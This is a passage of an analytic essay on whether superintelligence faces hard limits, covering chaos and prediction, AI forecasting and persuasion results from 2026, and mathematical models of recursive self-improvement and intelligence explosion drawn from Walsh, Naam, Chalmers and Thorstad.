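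Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still and aim the next shot. This removes the uncertainty that has built up, so they don't need to predict 12 bounces. If a player catches the ball after every two bounces, errors grow only 25-fold before the next correction. A commenter under *You can't predict a game of pinball* points out that control usually means avoiding situations where success depends on an extraordinary prediction. Another, under *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, says that a machine asked to solve a problem would look for plans that don't rely on predicting the unpredictable.

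Engineers often work this way too. A greenhouse protects crops from weather that its owner cannot forecast.

Chaos can make a system easier to steer, because a small push can have a large effect. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers wanted to send an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet, but it had too little fuel to force it onto the new path directly. They redirected it with small engine firings and several passes of the Moon, and in 1985 it became the first spacecraft to visit a comet. This method only works if the person steering can predict the effects of each push until the next one. Nobody could predict the effects of a small disturbance in the air well enough to choose one that would prevent a storm next month.

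The horizon also applies to people. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what a machine could predict, but argues that the machine could still outsmart us. When neither side can predict far ahead, the advantage goes to whichever plans better within the horizon or prepares for more of the possible outcomes.

### How much can a mind infer from little data?

A mind can also fail to predict something because it lacks the relevant facts. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky suggests that people greatly underestimate how much a superior intelligence could infer from little evidence. In the story, a human race more intelligent than ours receives a message from the stars at one bit per second. Its scientists notice that the message almost repeats after 16,384 bits, and that neighbouring groups of 32 bits differ in only a few places. From clues like these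 they work out that they are looking at a picture, and eventually learn a great deal about the senders' world.

Yudkowsky adds that by the third frame of a webcam video of a falling apple, a superintelligence would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. The computational physicist who blogs as titotal calls this claim wrong or at least misleading.

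A rough calculation supports titotal. Three frames show the apple at three heights, enough to calculate one acceleration, and a constant downward pull fits them exactly. In Newton's theory the pull weakens with distance from the Earth's centre, but over a fall of one metre it changes by only about three parts in ten million. A camera with a thousand rows of pixels cannot normally detect such a small change, and the effects that distinguish Einstein's theory from Newton's are hundreds of times smaller. A mind that listed every simple law of gravity might include Einstein's, as Yudkowsky says, but the video would give it almost no reason to prefer Einstein's to the others.

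His broader point is more convincing. In 1915 Einstein explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about since 1859. The evidence had been available all that time to anyone who could think of the right theory. People may already have the data to make other discoveries. Missing data limit what any mind can infer, but people may not have reached that limit.

A machine can also collect more data, though this takes time. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, discussed such delays in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asked how much more intelligence helps with a task and listed five things that can limit its benefit.

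| What holds intelligence back | Example | Type of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals take time to grow | Partly contingent, since better experiments can save time |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have more theories than results to test them with | Contingent on instruments |
| Intrinsic complexity | The paths of three bodies that attract one another are chaotic | Hard for long forecasts |
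| Constraints from humans | Laws, clinical trials and people's habits | Contingent |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Hard |

Amodei expects a powerful AI to find ways around many of these obstacles over time, though not around the laws of physics. He predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He has a commercial interest in AI, but his forecast illustrates how delays can rule out instant breakthroughs and still allow progress ten times faster than ours. The delays affect how soon a superintelligence could achieve something in the world, but they are not evidence that its thinking would be close to human level.

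### Predicting a life

People may be harder to predict than the weather, since there are no known equations for what they do. In the Fragile Families Challenge, reported in 2020, the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues tested how well people's lives can be predicted. They gave 160 research teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with almost 13,000 pieces of information about each, from the child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the family had lost its home.

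The researchers scored predictions on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error is only about a tenth smaller than it would be from guessing the average. A simple model that used four pieces of information did almost as well as the best machine learning models.

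These results count against the idea that enough computation can extract a person's future from a survey. They do not show how predictable a life would be to someone with better information. The surveys left out most of what happened in the families from day to day, and 4,000 families are few compared with 13,000 variables. Some of what decides a teenager's grades, such as an illness or a new teacher, also happened after the data ended, so no mind could have found it there.

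### The forecasting contests of 2026

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events such as elections. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They would be right if trained people already make nearly the best possible use of the available information and luck accounts for most of their remaining errors.

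Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting contests, announced in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI. It projected that AI systems could overtake them by mid-2027.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a field of hundreds. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth. In July the Forecasting Research Institute had suggested that AI systems matched superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on its own set of questions.

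*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares results like these to exhibition matches. He thinks they do not prove that AI equals people in a strict head-to-head contest, although a year earlier he thought AI could not compete at all. Comparing AI with people is also becoming harder because top human forecasters now use AI for their research.

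Matching the best people is well short of greatly exceeding them, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction could still prove right. But there are reasons to expect more improvement. In a 2015 study, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Skill was therefore what limited how far ahead the ordinary forecasters could see, and someone who had studied only them would have put the ceiling far too low. No one has shown that superforecasters have reached the ceiling.

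Machines can also do more work than people. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. The forecaster who works with the company says that AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week. Developers can also test a system on past events by withholding everything that happened afterwards, then change its instructions and try again, but people can't practise this way on events whose outcomes they remember.

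Money won on prediction markets is weaker evidence. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. But this was the sixth-best return in the history of the market he used, and the most successful of many gamblers are usually lucky as well as skilled.

Forecasting what will happen is also easier than forecasting what would happen if someone acted differently. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on questions such as how a cut in police funding would affect crime. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind superforecasters on these questions. Such questions matter most to anyone who wants to influence events, because choosing between two plans requires predicting the results of both. Only the prediction about the chosen plan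 can later be checked against what happens.

### Persuasion

A mind can also influence events by changing what people decide. *Artificial Influence* (2023) lists reasons why AI might become better at this than people. It can draft many replies and choose the most persuasive, it doesn't get tired, and it often costs less than a human persuader.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported results that support this expectation in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026). AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The debaters and canvassers were doing work they were trained for, so the results are strong evidence against a ceiling on persuasion at the level of human experts.

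Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the donation experiment only partly tests their prediction, which was about the harder task of persuading people to act against their own interests. Many donors are glad to have given. The conversations were also in writing, so the AI did not have to win anyone's trust face to face. And an AI that is three times as effective as a canvasser is still far from able to talk anyone into anything, because people can refuse to listen and some will not change their minds whatever they hear.

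Small effects can still add up. A canvasser talks to one household at a time, while an AI system can hold many thousands of conversations at once and use what it learns from each to improve the rest. It could change the result of a close election without predicting how any particular voter will behave.

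## What do terminal velocity and other analogies show?

The evidence on forecasting and persuasion covers only single abilities, but some people argue by analogy that intelligence as a whole will level off. They point out that a falling body stops accelerating at terminal velocity, nothing travels faster than light, and populations stop growing. These limits have different causes, so each analogy needs separate evidence that it applies to minds.

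### Terminal velocity

A skydiver speeds up until the drag of the air equals their weight, which happens at a speed of

v = √(2mg / ρC_dA)

Here m is the mass of the skydiver and equipment, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared), ρ is the density of the air, A is the area facing the airflow, and C_d is a number that depends on the body's shape. For a mass of 90 kilograms, an air density of 1 kilogram per cubic metre (roughly the density two kilometres up) and a C_dA of 0.58 square metres, the terminal velocity is about 55 metres per second.

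No law of nature prevents a skydiver from falling faster. Diving head first can cut C_dA to a quarter, which doubles the limit, while a parachute that increases C_dA a hundredfold cuts the limit to a tenth. Thin air also raises the limit. In October 2012 Felix Baumgartner jumped from a balloon 39 kilometres up and reached about 377 metres a second, 1.25 times the local speed of sound, at a height of about 28 kilometres. The air there is about 40 times thinner than at two kilometres, so the limit is about six times higher. He slowed down as he fell into thicker air.

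Terminal velocity is therefore a contingent limit. It shows that growth can level off far below any hard limit, but where it levels off depends on the details. Physicists know those details for a skydiver. Drag grows with the square of speed, so at speed u the acceleration is g(1 − u²/v²), where v is the terminal velocity. If the acceleration is 13 per cent below g at 20 metres a second, the terminal velocity must be about 55 metres a second, and anyone can calculate this long before the skydiver reaches it. Nobody has a similar law for intelligence, so we could not use a slowdown in AI progress to work out where that progress will stop.

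### Light, perpetual motion and S-curves

The speed of light is a hard limit that, unlike terminal velocity, does not depend on posture or equipment. In *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, the novelist Hugh Howey compares intelligence to it and suggests that intelligence may have a limit too. The comparison holds only if intelligence has a maximum that no design could pass. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence has such a maximum, but it cannot show how far below that maximum people are.

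Howey's other example is chess, where he says improvement in the best programs has slowed near a rating of just over 3,500. Without citing a source, he puts the human limit at around 3,000, which is higher than Magnus Carlsen's record rating. Chess programs may be levelling off, but far above the best human. Howey expects machines to reach their limit "at some multiple beyond us".

A perpetual-motion machine, unlike a faster skydiver, is impossible in any form. *What are the limits of superintelligence?*, an online essay, considers the suggestion that a machine that keeps improving itself is just as impossible. The laws of thermodynamics rule out perpetual motion, in part because no machine can give out more energy than it takes in. A similar argument about intelligence would need a law that no system can produce a more capable one. The essay finds no such law and points out that evolution,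 which has no intelligence, produced humans from apes.

The nearest thing to such a law is that a program with no outside data cannot produce anything whose Kolmogorov complexity is much greater than its own. This does not limit skill in the same way. The rules of Go and a method of learning from self-play can be described briefly, but they were enough to produce AlphaGo Zero, which plays far better than the people who wrote it.

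An S-curve describes growth that starts out exponential and flattens as it approaches a maximum. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A model published in 1960 extended the trend and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion.

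*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* generalizes the argument. The Earth still exists in its current form, so every self-reinforcing process in its history must have reached some limit. This is a good reason to expect that AI will reach a limit too, but not that the limit will be low. The human population, for example, has grown about a thousandfold since people began to farm.

A sceptic who used an S-curve to argue against superintelligence would need to know the curve's maximum, which is hard to estimate from its early part. On a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, a quantity at 1 grows 1 per cent more slowly than a pure exponential if its maximum is 100, and 0.01 per cent more slowly if its maximum is 10,000. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to detect the difference.

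The curve may also apply to only one method. In 1939 a German propeller aircraft reached 755 kilometres an hour, and no other piston-engined aircraft beat that for thirty years. But a jet flew at about 975 kilometres an hour in 1945.

### When each gain is smaller than the last

Walsh gives a mathematical reason why self-improvement might level off. A machine could improve itself infinitely many times and still stay below a fixed level. If each gain is half the size of the last, he says, the machine will never more than double its intelligence. This assumes that the first gain is half the starting level, so that the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which approaches 2.

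More generally, suppose the machine starts at 1, its first gain is g, and each later gain is r times the one before, where r is less than 1. Its intelligence then approaches

1 + g/(1 − r)

If g is 10 and r is 0.9, the limit is 101, and the machine passes 90 after only 21 improvements, even though each gain is smaller than the last.

Shrinking gains can still add up without limit. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes, this happens when gains shrink as 1/n. But a machine that started at 1 and gained 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on would need more than 12,000 improvements to reach 10, and about 10⁴³ to reach 100. In practice, the machine with a ceiling of 101 would get much further than this one.

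Nobody has measured g or r for AI, and Walsh offers his series only as an illustration. His evidence that improvement gets harder is that learning algorithms often stop improving at a task however much engineers adjust them. He also argues that being good at a task is different from being good at improving oneself. By 2016, neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but people made any improvements to the method behind them. People also find it easier to learn a particular task than to get better at learning in general.

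AI has since begun to help with its own development. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites a more efficient way to multiply matrices, found by an AI system in 2022, and describes such cases as minor. They weaken Walsh's argument that skill at tasks leaves the underlying methods unchanged, but they don't show that gains will continue.

### Naam's model of self-improvement

Naam's case against a sudden leap to superintelligence also includes a model of self-improvement. In a passage that Gwern quotes, he assumes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, so a mind of intelligence 2 is four times as hard to design as a mind of intelligence 1. In his example, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself, because twice the team's ability is enough for a mind of intelligence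 √2, or about 1.4, which is 70 per cent of 2.

The example contradicts itself because, by the same rule, a team of intelligence 1 could design only an AI of intelligence 1, yet it has just built one of intelligence 2. A follow-up post by Naam assumes that a mind of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2. On the simplest reading, a mind of intelligence x can then create one of intelligence 2√x, and the series rises towards 4.

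That ceiling depends on each AI designing its successor from scratch. An AI could instead start from its own design and spend its effort only on the extra difficulty. The table compares the two cases, using the same squared difficulty for both.

| Generation | Each AI starts from scratch | Each AI builds on its own design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 6.8 |
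| 5 | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| Long run | Approaches 4 | Gains nearly 2 each time, without limit |

Neither column shows a runaway explosion, so Naam's conclusion about speed still holds. If difficulty rises exponentially instead, even an AI that builds on its own design soon improves only very slowly.

Gwern objects that Naam assumes fixed resources. That assumption might fit an AI that could never leave a single computer, but Gwern doubts that such an AI could be very intelligent. In the version that starts from scratch, ten times the resources would raise the ceiling from 4 to 40. Naam mentions that his model leaves out new hardware added over time. Because resources are finite, adding more would raise the ceiling but not remove it.

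Even a ceiling of 4 is high in this model, because it means four times the ability of the entire team that built the first AI, and the model measures only ability at AI research. In *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, a reply to Naam, Hertling (2014) compares the question to Drake's equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations from several quantities that nobody knows precisely. The comparison fits because small changes to Naam's assumptions turn a ceiling into endless growth.

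### Chalmers's list of obstacles

Chalmers sorts possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion into three groups. Structural obstacles concern which minds are possible and which minds can design them. Correlation obstacles arise if skill at designing machines does not bring other abilities. Manifestation obstacles keep people or machines from using abilities they have.

| Obstacle | What would happen | Would it make superintelligence impossible? |
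|---|---|---|
| Structural: limits on possible minds | No mind could be much more intelligent than a person | Yes |
| Structural: no take-off | Better minds are possible, but people cannot design the first one | No |
| Structural: diminishing returns | Each gain leads to a smaller one | No, though self-improvement might stall early |
| Correlation | Machines get better at designing machines, but not at much else | No, since another method might work |
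| Manifestation | People or machines choose not to go on, or a disaster stops them | No |

*Why AI may not foom* quotes Chalmers, who calls diminishing returns "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle". He answers that a 10 per cent increase in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10 per cent in the next generation. His example is Alan Turing. He thinks Turing's advantage over an average person was relatively small but made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important.

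Thorstad replies that one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that returns will stay high. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines. Both objections are sound, and they leave Chalmers without good evidence that gains will stay as large. They do not show how quickly the gains will shrink.

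### Slower growth and a low ceiling

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen:

1. Such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find.
3. A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
4. Growth runs into shortages of resources and the laws of physics.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

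He says explicitly that these reasons do not make the singularity physically impossible. By his own figures, a thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years if intelligence grew by 2 per cent a year, and about 20 years if it doubled every two years. In one of Bostrom's models, it takes 17.9 months. All three reach the same level at different speeds, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence has no time limit.

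There is good evidence that ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 US-approved drugs. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. The productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad cites this fall in the 2022 draft of his paper to argue against Bostrom's suggestion that computing capacity doubled every 18 months on roughly constant effort. Companies kept up that pace only by putting far more people and money into research.

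The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. Falling productivity made each step of that growth more expensive but didn't stop it.

If AI systems do the research themselves, better software also increases the number of researchers that the same hardware can run. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a model in which the efficiency of AI software, A, then grows at a rate proportional to A^(1 + λ − β). The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much additional researchers speed up progress, allowing for duplicated work. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 1.3, efficiency grows only as the square of time, but still without limit. The model has to break down at some point, because software cannot become infinitely efficient,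 but the increasing difficulty of finding ideas does not by itself determine where that happens.

It is unclear whether λ or β is larger. *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper by Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author, defends the hypothesis against recent critics. The discussion of the paper includes an estimate of λ/β for software that solves linear programming problems, a common type of planning calculation. The 90 per cent range is 0.82 to 2.42, so growth could be slower or faster than exponential. Critics in that discussion also doubt that a thousand copies of one AI would add as much as a thousand different researchers, because the copies would share blind spots.

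Bottlenecks limit speed in a similar way. Thorstad points out that if only nine-tenths of a process can be sped up, the whole can become at most ten times faster. If AI research has a slow part of this size, such as building chip factories, that would rule out an explosion within days. But research at ten times the present pace would still fit a decade of progress into each year.

The last of Thorstad's reasons depends on how one measures ability. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*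 concludes that it is unclear whether progress in chess is better described as linear or exponential.

Weather prediction fits Thorstad's argument better, because a day of warning is a natural unit and each extra day takes far more computation. Even so, linear growth in days of warning is only a reason to expect slow progress. The evidence for a ceiling comes from Lorenz's work on the atmosphere, which would apply however quickly machines improved.
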